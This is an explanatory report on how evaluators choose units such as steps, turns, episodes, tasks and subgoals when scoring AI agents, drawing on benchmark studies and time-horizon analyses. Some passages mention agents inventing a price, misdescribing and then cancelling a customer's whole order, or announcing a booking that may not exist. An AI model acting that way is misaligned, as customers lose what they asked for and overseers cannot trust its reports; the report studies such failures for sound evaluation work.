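# Choosing the unit of analysis when evaluating AI agents

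## What can be counted as one piece of an agent's behaviour?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model acts through tools, such as a database query or a web browser, receives the result and acts again until it reaches a stopping point. Evaluators give an agent a goal, let it run and judge the record it leaves, which can hold hundreds of actions. Anyone who wants to report a failure rate, or to claim that an agent behaves predictably, must first decide what counts as one observation, which researchers call the unit of analysis. The unit might be a single action, an exchange with a user, a whole run or a recurring sequence of actions, and the failure rate calculated from the same record can differ with each choice.

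### From the loop to the log

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user. Each prompt normally contains all of the previous one, so a misleading result from an early call remains in the model's input for later steps. When the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and from then on the model's input differs from the full record.

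Suppose a customer tells an online shop's agent that a kettle arrived cracked, and asks for a refund. The agent offers a choice between a card refund and store credit, and the customer picks the card. The log might look like this:

| Turn | Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Looks up the order | Kettle £38, delivery £4 |
| 1 | 2 | Opens the refund policy | Item price refundable, to card or as credit |
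| 1 | 3 | Asks the customer: card or credit? | (end of turn) |
| 2 | 4 | Requests a card refund of £42 | Rejected: more than the item price |
| 2 | 5 | Requests a card refund of £38 | Accepted |
| 2 | 6 | Confirms the refund to the customer | (end of turn) |

A *step* is one model call, together with the tool calls it makes and their results, so the log has six steps, two of which consist only of a message. A *turn* is everything the agent does between one user message and the next, so the log has two turns. An *episode* is one run of an agent from a fresh start to a stopping point, which here is the whole log. A *trajectory* is the full record of an episode. The table only summarises a trajectory, which would include the exact wording of every message, call and result.

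A *task* is a goal with a rule for deciding whether the agent met it. Here the rule could be that the shop's payment database ends up with exactly one refund of £38 to the customer's card. An evaluator can run the same task a hundred times, restoring the database between runs, which gives a hundred episodes of one task. OpenAI's documentation for its Agents API, a developer service, defines a *session* as a conversation that keeps its settings, history and saved work over time. If the customer comes back the next morning to ask when the money will arrive, the session gains a third turn.

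The choice of unit matters even in a run of only six steps. An agent completed a task in six steps over two turns, although the payment system rejected one of the steps. An evaluator who looks only at how each turn ended finds nothing wrong, while an evaluator who marks down any turn with a rejected call finds fault with one of the two turns.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. Typical novice sessions had about five actions per message, while expert ones had about twelve. The amount of behaviour in a turn therefore varies, and an error rate per turn would compare short stretches of work for novices with much longer ones for experts.

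Developers and researchers also use these words differently. Bolin uses "turn" as defined above, for the whole passage from user input to agent response. In OpenAI's *Runner*, a reference page for programmers, a turn is one call to the model with any tool calls it makes, which this report calls a step. By that count the kettle log has six turns, and a limit of five would have stopped the agent before it confirmed the refund. In OpenAI's Agents API, a message that the user sends while the agent is working steers the current turn and does not start a new one. In *ClawMark* (2026), a benchmark of simulated office work, one turn is one working day and contains many tool calls. The meaning of "step" varies less, although *BenchTrace* (2026) defines it as a single action with the observation that follows, so a model call with two tool calls could count as two steps there and one here.

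### Anthropic's vocabulary

Developers who build their own tests may know the terms in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, some of which differ from those used here. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, as it is in this report. Each attempt at a task is a *trial*, which this report calls an episode. A *transcript*, or "trajectory", is the complete record of a trial, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. The terms defined above include no equivalent for *outcome*, which is useful because what the agent says in its closing message can differ from what it did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, which is recorded in the transcript, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

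In the guide's sample refund task, the conversation, the final state and individual steps of one trial are each scored separately. A language model grades the conversation for empathy and clear explanation. A check of the final state looks for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another check looks for particular tool calls, including one that verifies the customer's identity. The transcript is also capped at ten turns.

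An evaluator can also count several trials as one observation. Anthropic describes two such measures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If the trials are independent, an agent that succeeds in 75% of them has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%.

### Four separate choices

People who argue about the right unit are often arguing about different decisions: what the evaluator records, scores, samples independently, and draws a conclusion about. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) draws most of these distinctions for laboratory biology, separating the entity that researchers measure, the entity they randomly and independently assign to a treatment, and the entity they want to draw a conclusion about. For agents, recording should be treated as a separate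 decision because the company that holds the data often cannot see a whole run.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how the way behaviour is recorded limits the units that can be analysed. On its public API, through which other companies build agents on Claude, Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions, so it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of these calls, but not necessarily half of all deployments, because an agent that makes ninety calls counts nine times as much as one that makes ten. Anthropic acknowledges this bias. In Claude Code, its own product, it could follow work from start to finish and so measure the length of turns, which it could not have done from isolated tool calls. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes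 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Even with a complete record of an episode, an evaluator has to choose what to score. *EnvOS* (2026), a set of tests in which a record or a policy changes while a computer-using agent is at work, separates outcome measures from trajectory measures. The outcome measures depend on the application's final state, while the trajectory measures capture, among other things, whether the agent went back to the source of its information. An agent can reach the correct outcome without going back if it received the current value directly, and it can also go back and still fail. A score for checking sources therefore can't replace a score for getting the answer right, although both come from the same episode.

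The sample size is the number of units the evaluator samples independently, as Lazic and colleagues illustrate with mice. A researcher who suspects that male mice have heavier brains than females could weigh one male and one female brain five times each, or weigh five of each once. Both designs give ten measurements, but the first includes only two mice. The steps of one episode are more like repeated weighings than new mice, so counting each step as a separate sample can overstate how much evidence an evaluation contains.

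The conclusion may also be about something broader than one task. Lazic and colleagues point out that a claim about outbred and inbred mice in general needs several strains of each kind, no matter how many animals a researcher has from one strain. Similarly, a hundred episodes of the kettle task can show how reliably an agent handles that request, but they show little about how it handles customer service in general. Evaluating that would take many different tasks.

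Anthropic's study of coding sessions used a different unit for each of the four choices, so calling the session "the unit" would describe only the scoring. The study recorded transcripts and automatic logs, and it scored each session for success. Because one person can contribute many sessions, it computed confidence intervals on distinct accounts when comparing occupations. Its conclusion was about occupations: people in software-related jobs reached success with verifiable evidence, such as passing tests, in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs.

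### Forty bad turns

The choice of what to score can greatly change the headline figure. Suppose an agent is evaluated on 100 episodes of 20 turns each, and in 40 of the 2,000 turns it tells the customer something false about the refund policy. The share of bad turns is 2% wherever they occur, but the share of episodes with at least one bad turn depends on how the bad turns are distributed across episodes.

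| Where the 40 bad turns fall | Bad turns | Episodes with a bad turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in each of 10 episodes | 2% | 10% |
| 1 in each of 40 episodes | 2% | 40% |

Suppose an evaluation has 100 episodes of 20 turns each, and 40 of the 2,000 turns are bad. Those 40 turns could all fall in two episodes or each fall in a different one, so a bad-turn rate of 2% is compatible with anything from 2% to 40% of episodes containing a bad turn. Similarly, if we know only that 10% of episodes contained a bad turn, the number of bad turns could be anywhere from 10 to 200, or 0.5% to 10% of the total.

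For a shop whose customers each have one conversation, the episode figure gives the share of customers who receive false information, and the difference between one in ten and four in ten is large. The turn figure is more useful for estimating how many statements a reviewer would have to correct. The clustering also hints at the cause, since four bad turns in one episode may all come from a single early misreading that stayed in the prompt, while forty scattered ones would point to a fault that can appear in almost any conversation. Neither percentage measures whether the customers got their refunds, because an agent can make no bad turns and still not complete the task.

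### The agent in its environment

Steps, turns and episodes divide up a record of behaviour, but an evaluator also has to decide whose behaviour the record shows. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators have treated the model as the thing under test, and that for agents the relevant unit is now the "agent-in-environment".

Cherep and colleagues begin their argument with two human negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening for shared values and persuading, the other by making threats. Behavioural scientists use the term equifinality for cases like this, where different processes lead to the same end point. Someone who saw only the discounts could not tell the two negotiators apart. The second example is a pair of customer-service agents that both earn a "satisfied" rating. One asks clarifying questions and works with the customer towards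 a solution. The other immediately offers compensation, such as a full refund, which may encourage opportunistic complaints.

They define M as the evaluation metric and φ as the property of interest, such as the agent's strategy. If two agents A and B have M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B), then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test adds a measure T, taken from the trajectories, that differs between the agents whenever φ does. For the customer-service pair, an evaluator could vary the difficulty of the complaint and count the turns of dialogue. An agent that behaves the same way for every complaint is probably following a superficial script. No single episode could reveal this, because the evidence is how behaviour changes from one environment to another.

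In the kettle log, the agent asked for £42 and the payment tool refused. If the tool had accepted any amount, the same request would have overpaid the customer and failed the task, although the model's output at step 4 would have been identical. The success therefore belongs to the agent and the payment tool together. Anthropic makes part of this point when it notes that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness in combination. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, apply a similar idea to single replies, which they count as agent behaviour only when they are part of an unfolding task, interaction or consequential setting. They also suggest changing the prompts, roles and objectives to find the source of a pattern. If the pattern persists, it probably comes from the underlying model, and if it shifts, it probably comes from the setting.

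Cherep and colleagues' scenarios are invented, so they show that an outcome score can hide a difference in behaviour but not how often it does. The paper cites some supporting evidence from Voelcker and colleagues (2024), who found that two supposedly equivalent versions of a task changed the ranking of standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Cherep and colleagues argue that adding more metrics is not enough, because two agents can tie on every metric and still differ in strategy, and because nobody can score a property before someone has identified it and found a way to measure it. This argument is persuasive for unfamiliar behaviour but weaker for known problems such as needless refunds, which an evaluator can count. Cherep and colleagues also accept that ordinary benchmarks work well where the metric captures the property of interest. Their proposal specifies what a conclusion should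 be about but not how long one observation should be, so an evaluator who adopts it may still score steps, turns or episodes.

### Fixed and empirical units

Segmentation means cutting a trajectory into units. An evaluator can define *fixed units*, such as a turn or a window of ten steps, before seeing the behaviour, or use *empirical units*, whose boundaries are found in the recorded behaviour. For example, if many refund logs contained a rejected payment followed by a corrected amount and an accepted payment, an analyst might treat that sequence as one unit of repair. In the kettle log, that unit would cover only steps 4 and 5 of the turn. A theoretical paper, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), draws boundaries by intention. It uses "episode" differently from this report, to mean a stretch of behaviour that begins when an intention becomes active and ends when the agent fulfils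 it, suspends it or holds it back. By that definition, the kettle log could contain one episode or several, depending on whether checking the refund policy counts as a separate intention.

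## Do good turns add up to completed tasks?

Evaluators often score agents turn by turn, but the people who deploy agents care mostly about whole tasks. The simplest way to estimate the chance of completing a task is to multiply the success rates of its turns. If a task takes 20 turns and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the agent completes the task with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The probability is 82% if each turn succeeds 99% of the time, and 12% if each succeeds 90% of the time.

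Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work backwards from a chosen success rate to the length of task an agent can manage. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, its success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent that is right 95% of the time drops below a 50% chance of success at the 14th step, while one that is right 99% of the time does so at the 69th. Four extra percentage points of accuracy make the manageable task about five times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

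### What the multiplication assumes

Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and state that it assumes accuracy is the same at every step, accuracy does not depend on earlier steps, and a single error ruins the task. The last assumption fails in the kettle refund, where the agent corrected its rejected request and completed the task. If agents repaired half of their errors, or if half did not affect the result, the 20-turn agent with 95% accuracy would complete about 60% of its tasks instead of 36%.

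Whether errors are independent matters just as much because, as with the forty bad turns, the completion rate depends on how the errors cluster. If one bad turn is enough to ruin a 20-turn task, an agent with a turn score of 95% could complete anywhere from 0% to 95% of its tasks. It would complete none if every episode had one bad turn, and 95% if all the bad turns fell in the same few episodes.

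The multiplication is exact if each factor is the probability of getting a turn right given that all earlier turns were right. *Gold-history evaluation* estimates something close to these probabilities. The evaluator gives the model a correct record of everything so far, scores its next decision, and restores the correct record before the decision after that. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the agent has to continue from its own earlier decisions, including the bad ones, so only this kind of test can show whether it recovers from a mistake or makes it worse.

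### The Dialpad study

Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, used both methods on the same customer-support work at the company Dialpad. They tested four small open models (Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion) before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations. To make the examples, one copy of GPT-5 played the customer and another played the agent in 130 workflows. Two other models checked the 1,800 resulting conversations and approved 1,027.

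The test set was 84 further conversations containing 542 decisions by the agent, of which 376 were replies and 166 were tool calls. Laskar and colleagues call each decision a turn, although it is closer to a step as defined above. They scored the models in five ways:

| Protocol | What it measures | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Word overlap with the reference reply, given a correct history | 24.8 | 49.2 |
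| Gold-history turn success | Share of all 542 decisions that a judge model accepts | 28.5% | 47.7% |
| Strict tool correctness | Share of 166 tool calls that match the reference exactly | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Closed-loop replay | Completed workflows, out of 77 that need tools | 0 for every model | 8 for the best model |
| Holistic judgment | Replays of those 77 that a judge model accepts as a whole | 0 for every model | 0 for every model |

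The first three rows are averages over the four models. In the closed-loop replay, a program supplied the customer's messages, and the model's history contained its own earlier replies. A tool call that matched the reference received the recorded result, and any other call received an error, with up to two retries. A mechanical check counted a workflow as complete if the model reached the end with no tool error outstanding. The larger Qwen3 model completed eight workflows after fine-tuning, the smaller one completed three, and the Gemma models completed none. The holistic judge then read the same replays and checked whether the agent had met the customer's goal with no policy violations or tool errors. It rejected every replay, including the eleven that had passed the mechanical check.

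Part of the gap arises because the overall turn score averages replies with tool calls. About seven in ten decisions were replies, and the judge's acceptance rate for those rose from 33.2% to 58.4%, while the rate for tool calls rose only from 17.8% to 23.7%. The smaller Gemma model's overall turn score rose from 20.1% to 41.1%, but its exact tool accuracy fell from 3.0% to zero. An evaluator who saw only the overall score would have missed the decline in tool accuracy, even though tool calls are what move money or change a booking.

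Laskar and colleagues also attribute the gap to early errors that spread through the rest of the conversation. This is plausible, but they report no measure of it, and completion rates could be this low without it. The best model's turn score after fine-tuning was 54.6%, and the median conversation had six decisions. If each decision succeeded independently at that rate, all six would succeed only 2.6% of the time. The model completed 10.4% of the tool workflows, helped by the retries and a completion rule that ignored bad replies.

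The turn scores also ranked the four fine-tuned models correctly. The model with the highest score completed the most workflows, the next completed the second most, and the two lowest completed none. This is weak evidence, because there were only four models and their completion rates were all near zero. Still, the study gives more reason to doubt turn scores as an estimate of completion than as a way to choose between models.

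The study's limits make the zeros hard to interpret. The data come from one company's private set of workflows, and the models are far smaller than those behind leading agents. The exact-match rule was also strict. The judge accepted 32.5% of the best model's tool calls as reasonable, but only 18.1% matched the reference. Because the replay returned an error for every mismatch, some acceptable calls had failed in the conversations the holistic judge read.

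The customer's side of each conversation was fixed too. If an agent asks for a photograph of the cracked kettle before offering a choice of refund, a scripted customer may still answer "the card, please". *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) rejects scripted users because an agent's replies may diverge from the conversation the script was written for. Some of the failed workflows would probably have succeeded with a live customer, but the scripted study has no live comparison from which to estimate how many.

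### How one turn affects the next

To test whether earlier errors make later ones more likely, an evaluator has to compare the same turn after different histories. Sinha and colleagues did this with a deliberately simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

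All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the best of them, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To test whether length alone explained this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start because of the conversation's length. It fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

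Larger models handled length better than smaller ones, but not errors. At turn 100, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when every earlier answer was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers grew. They would have scored almost full marks on a gold-history test, where every earlier answer is correct, and the test would not have revealed this decline.

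Some models do not self-condition. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting older turns from the history helped models without such reasoning, but this works only when the agent no longer needs the information in those turns.

Keeping a running total is very different from customer service, but Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in published records of failed agent runs. They judged that it resembled about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. They based these figures on their reading of annotators' comments and did not insert any errors, so the figures suggest that the problem occurs in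 agents but do not measure its effect.

*TIDE* (2026) uses a narrower measure that a program can compute, the share of an agent's actions that repeat a cycle that has just brought it back to where it started. On WebShop, this share was 36.7% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 5.7% for one with 30 billion, and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger models repeated themselves this way far less, even though size did not eliminate self-conditioning in the arithmetic task. How far one bad turn leads to another depends on the model and the kind of error, so no single correction to the multiplication will work for every agent.

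Turns can also depend on one another because the user reveals the task in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into fragments. The instructions covered six kinds of work, including code, database queries and arithmetic. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready, then adds at most one fact per turn. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each setting, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

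Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when the model received it whole. (The caption to the paper's opening figure gives 35%.) As a control, Laban and colleagues presented all the pieces at once as a list, and the models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording did not explain the drop. Splitting an instruction in two was enough to lower scores in the two models they tested this way. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it after new facts had made it wrong.

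Scores fell mostly because the models became less reliable. Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores for each instruction. The 90th percentile, a measure of what a model can do on a good run, fell by 16%, while the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 76.6, well below the 93.0 it scored when given the whole instruction at once.

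Translation was an exception. When the simulated user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, neither of the two models tested did noticeably worse than when given the whole document at once. Each pair of sentences can mostly stand alone, so a good translation of one pair remains good whatever comes next. In the snowball problem, however, every new fact can change the answer. Turn scores are a better guide to the finished job when the work divides into independent parts than when a later turn can invalidate an earlier one.

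The two reasoning models in this experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others, which seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' result. This is probably because a new fact about melting snowballs required the models to revise their solutions, whereas Sinha and colleagues' models could add each number without reconsidering earlier answers. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse than the ones they tested, in which simulated users always supplied every necessary fact by the end. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

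### Scoring subgoals

If turns are too small a unit and whole tasks too coarse, an evaluator can score subgoals, the intermediate results that a task requires. In the kettle example, these might be finding the order, learning whether the customer wants a card refund or credit, and paying £38. The evaluator writes subgoals in advance, whereas segmentation finds stages in an existing record.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It has 305 tasks with about nine subgoals each, which the agent must complete in order. A language model drafted the subgoals and people checked them. Annotators then labelled every step of recorded runs with the subgoal it addressed, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Wang and colleagues used these labels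 to choose a judge model, which scored the agents in the table below. The last column shows how many tasks each agent would complete if every task had nine subgoals and the agent's success on each were independent of the others.

| Agent's model | Feasible subgoals completed | Tasks with all feasible subgoals completed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 77.7% | 28% |
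| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 75.7% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 74.8% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.2% | 74.4% | 53% |

Multiplication greatly underestimates all four, because missed subgoals cluster. An agent that gets stuck on the third subgoal also misses the six that depend on it, while most other runs miss none. Some tasks have fewer than nine feasible subgoals, but this difference is too small to explain the underestimate.

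The top agent also differs between the two scores. Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks, and GPT-5.6 Luna completed the most subgoals. If tasks are of roughly similar length, Opus 4.8 missed about 60% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Luna missed about 27%. Luna's failures would therefore leave less for a person to finish. Opus 4.8 is slightly better for work that has no value until it is complete.

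The judge's accuracy is a reason to evaluate subgoals rather than steps. The best judge model agreed with the annotators on the final status of 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% agreement between people. It scored 74.7 on a 100-point agreement scale when judging whether a particular step had made progress, compared with 94.1 for people. The screen usually shows whether an agent has saved a file, but it is often debatable whether opening a certain menu brought the agent closer to saving it, for example when the agent is still searching for the right option.

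The share of subgoals an agent completes can still overstate its success. An agent that finds the customer's order and asks about the refund but never pays it has met two of three subgoals, even though the customer gets nothing. The final share also doesn't reflect how long the agent took. Opus 5 completed every subgoal in some runs despite long detours, one of which lasted 59 steps.

Chong and colleagues also measure when an agent makes progress. They check its record against short notes such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and define progress as the share of notes it has satisfied. One of their metrics is the area under the curve of progress against turns, which is higher when progress comes early. Another divides final progress by the number of turns the agent needed to reach it. On a task about finding a reminder, GPT-5 and the smaller Mistral Nemo had the same final progress and the same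 progress per turn (0.20), but the area was 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Mistral Nemo.

The records show that the difference arose because Mistral Nemo called its tools in the first turn and asked for clarification afterwards, while GPT-5 asked first. Acting before asking therefore scored higher on the area metric, though it is close to the habit that Laban and colleagues blame for many failures. Chong and colleagues recommend the area metric for tasks where early progress has value in itself, such as a search that narrows later choices, and the per-turn figure for other tasks. An early lead is a doubtful advantage when handling a refund, because a hasty payment may be hard to undo.

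### Finding the step that went wrong

Scoring small units still has practical advantages. In a gold-history test, an evaluator can score each of 542 decisions separately, without a simulated customer or working tools, and can easily repeat the test after every change to the model. Separate scores also help developers see what to fix. A failed task doesn't show where the problem is, whereas Dialpad's separate scores for replies and tool calls showed that the problem was in the tool calls.

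Finding the step that caused a failure is much harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. For each run, people marked the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating such systems, reports that the best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and that some methods did worse than chance. The guide warns against blaming the last visible error, which may be only a symptom. In one of Chong and colleagues' airline runs, the agent invented a price of $2,613, which prevented it from making the booking, and then made three more errors. Counting bad steps would give a total of four faults, although a developer would have only one to fix.

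Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, report better results with LiteTrajEval. This system shortens the trajectory, uses fixed rules to mark suspicious tool outputs, and asks a language model once for a list of likely failing steps. They tested it on 73 failed runs, 44 from general multi-agent work and 29 from a simulated retail desk. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, it flagged a problem in 69 of them. In the flagged runs, it listed a suspected step within three steps of 83% of the human-marked failures in the general work and 82% in retail. The figures were 45% and 59% for AgentRx, an earlier system that makes several model calls per run. Judging all 73 runs cost about $0.42, compared with $2.46 for AgentRx.

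These figures are not comparable with the 14.2% for Who&When, which required the exact step. LiteTrajEval can also flag several steps, and Phan and colleagues' measure doesn't penalize wrong guesses. Every run in the test had failed, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for successful runs. A rough location may be enough for a developer who will read the surrounding log anyway, but a company that wants to count errors per step needs more precision than this test demonstrates.

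In some runs, even people could reasonably disagree about which step caused the failure. One retail customer wanted to cancel a garden hose and keep the rest of an order. At step 31 the agent told the customer that it could cancel the hose, and at step 33 it made a call that cancelled the whole order. The annotators marked step 33. LiteTrajEval listed steps 31 and 33, as well as step 35, where the agent reported the cancellation. The failure arguably began at step 31, because the customer agreed to the cancellation based on a false description. Some of the error in locating failures may therefore come from requiring a single step when the mistake took several.

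## What counts as one task or one episode when agents work for hours or days?

An agent that refunds a kettle and an agent that rebuilds the shop's payment system have each completed one task, although a person might need five minutes for the refund and a month for the rebuild. A completion rate gives both tasks the same weight, so it depends on the mix of tasks in the test, and an evaluator could raise it by adding a hundred easy refunds.

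### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In its original study, it paid people to attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to predict an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is defined the same way.

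The horizon measures the size of the work by how long it takes people, not how long the agent runs. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in far less time, since agents that succeed are usually much faster than people.

The scale also depends on whose time is measured. METR's times are for someone who has the right skills but is new to the project. An expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary that compares METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies. The commentary estimates that the real tasks agents can complete with 80% success are about nine minutes long for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's chart gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. If an expert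 is ten times faster, those four hours become 24 minutes, which would explain most of the gap. The commentary rejects this explanation because METR-style estimates for the newest models are 33 times OpenAI's figure. However, those estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, so they are weaker evidence than runs on timed tasks.

Even when the human times all come from one kind of person, tasks that take people longer are not always harder for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose almost linearly with that logarithm. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to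 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. This is the multiplication of turn success rates from the previous section, with minutes in place of turns. If T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

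S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50).

If the 50% horizon works like a half-life, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This one number would describe the agent's reliability at every task length. For example, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

We can check this ratio using METR's figures. The table uses results from METR's original set of tasks, including those for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 that tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

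| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the rate is constant | 80% horizon from METR | Ratio of METR's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

All three models have ratios below 0.32, and Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in late 2025, has the lowest. Its 50% horizon is about three times that of o3, but its 80% horizon is only seven minutes longer. METR takes both horizons from the same fitted curve, so the ratio between them measures how gently the curve slopes and doesn't compare two separate experiments.

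Ord has since given up the constant rate. In his February 2026 essay *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k. The formula becomes S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^k), a version of the Weibull distribution. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

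With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 44 minutes, which is much closer to METR's figure of 27 minutes than the 93 minutes predicted by a constant rate. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k, which would have explained the remaining gap, but Hamilton's estimate of its k was similar to those for other agents. Ord is puzzled by this and suspects noise, because there is little data for any single model.

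### Easy and hard tasks in one average

A falling failure rate could mean that agents become more reliable once they are well into a task. It could also arise because the test mixes tasks that suit the agent with tasks that don't. Suppose that at every task length, the agent handles 60% of tasks well, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% badly, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Within each group, the failure rate is constant, as Ord first proposed.

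| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Success at 27 minutes | Success at 4 h 49 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles well | 60% | 98% | 83% |
| Handles badly | 40% | 54% | 0.1% |
| All tasks | 100% | 80% | 50% |

This invented mixture reproduces both of Opus 4.5's horizons, even though the risk of failure never falls as the agent works on a task. When tasks take 27 minutes, the agent still completes many of the kind it handles badly. When they take about five hours, it completes almost none of that kind, and success falls only slowly as tasks get longer still, because the other kind has such a long half-life. "A 50% chance at five-hour tasks" would therefore not describe the agent's performance on either kind.

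METR's scores can't separate the two explanations, because they record only whether the agent completed each task. To find out whether the failure rate falls during a task, an evaluator would have to record when the agent went wrong, perhaps by scoring subgoals.

There is some evidence that agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI's report on its own use of coding agents, gives success rates without human help of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. These figures do not control for task length, so monitoring may score well partly because it takes less time.

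Figures from the same report provide a rough test of whether the failure rate is constant on real work. By October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the longer tasks took about twice as long on average, a constant failure rate would predict 0.46², or 21%, for them. In March, agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks, which would predict 5% for the longer ones, but OpenAI reported 13%. In both months, success fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, as it did on METR's tasks. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times.

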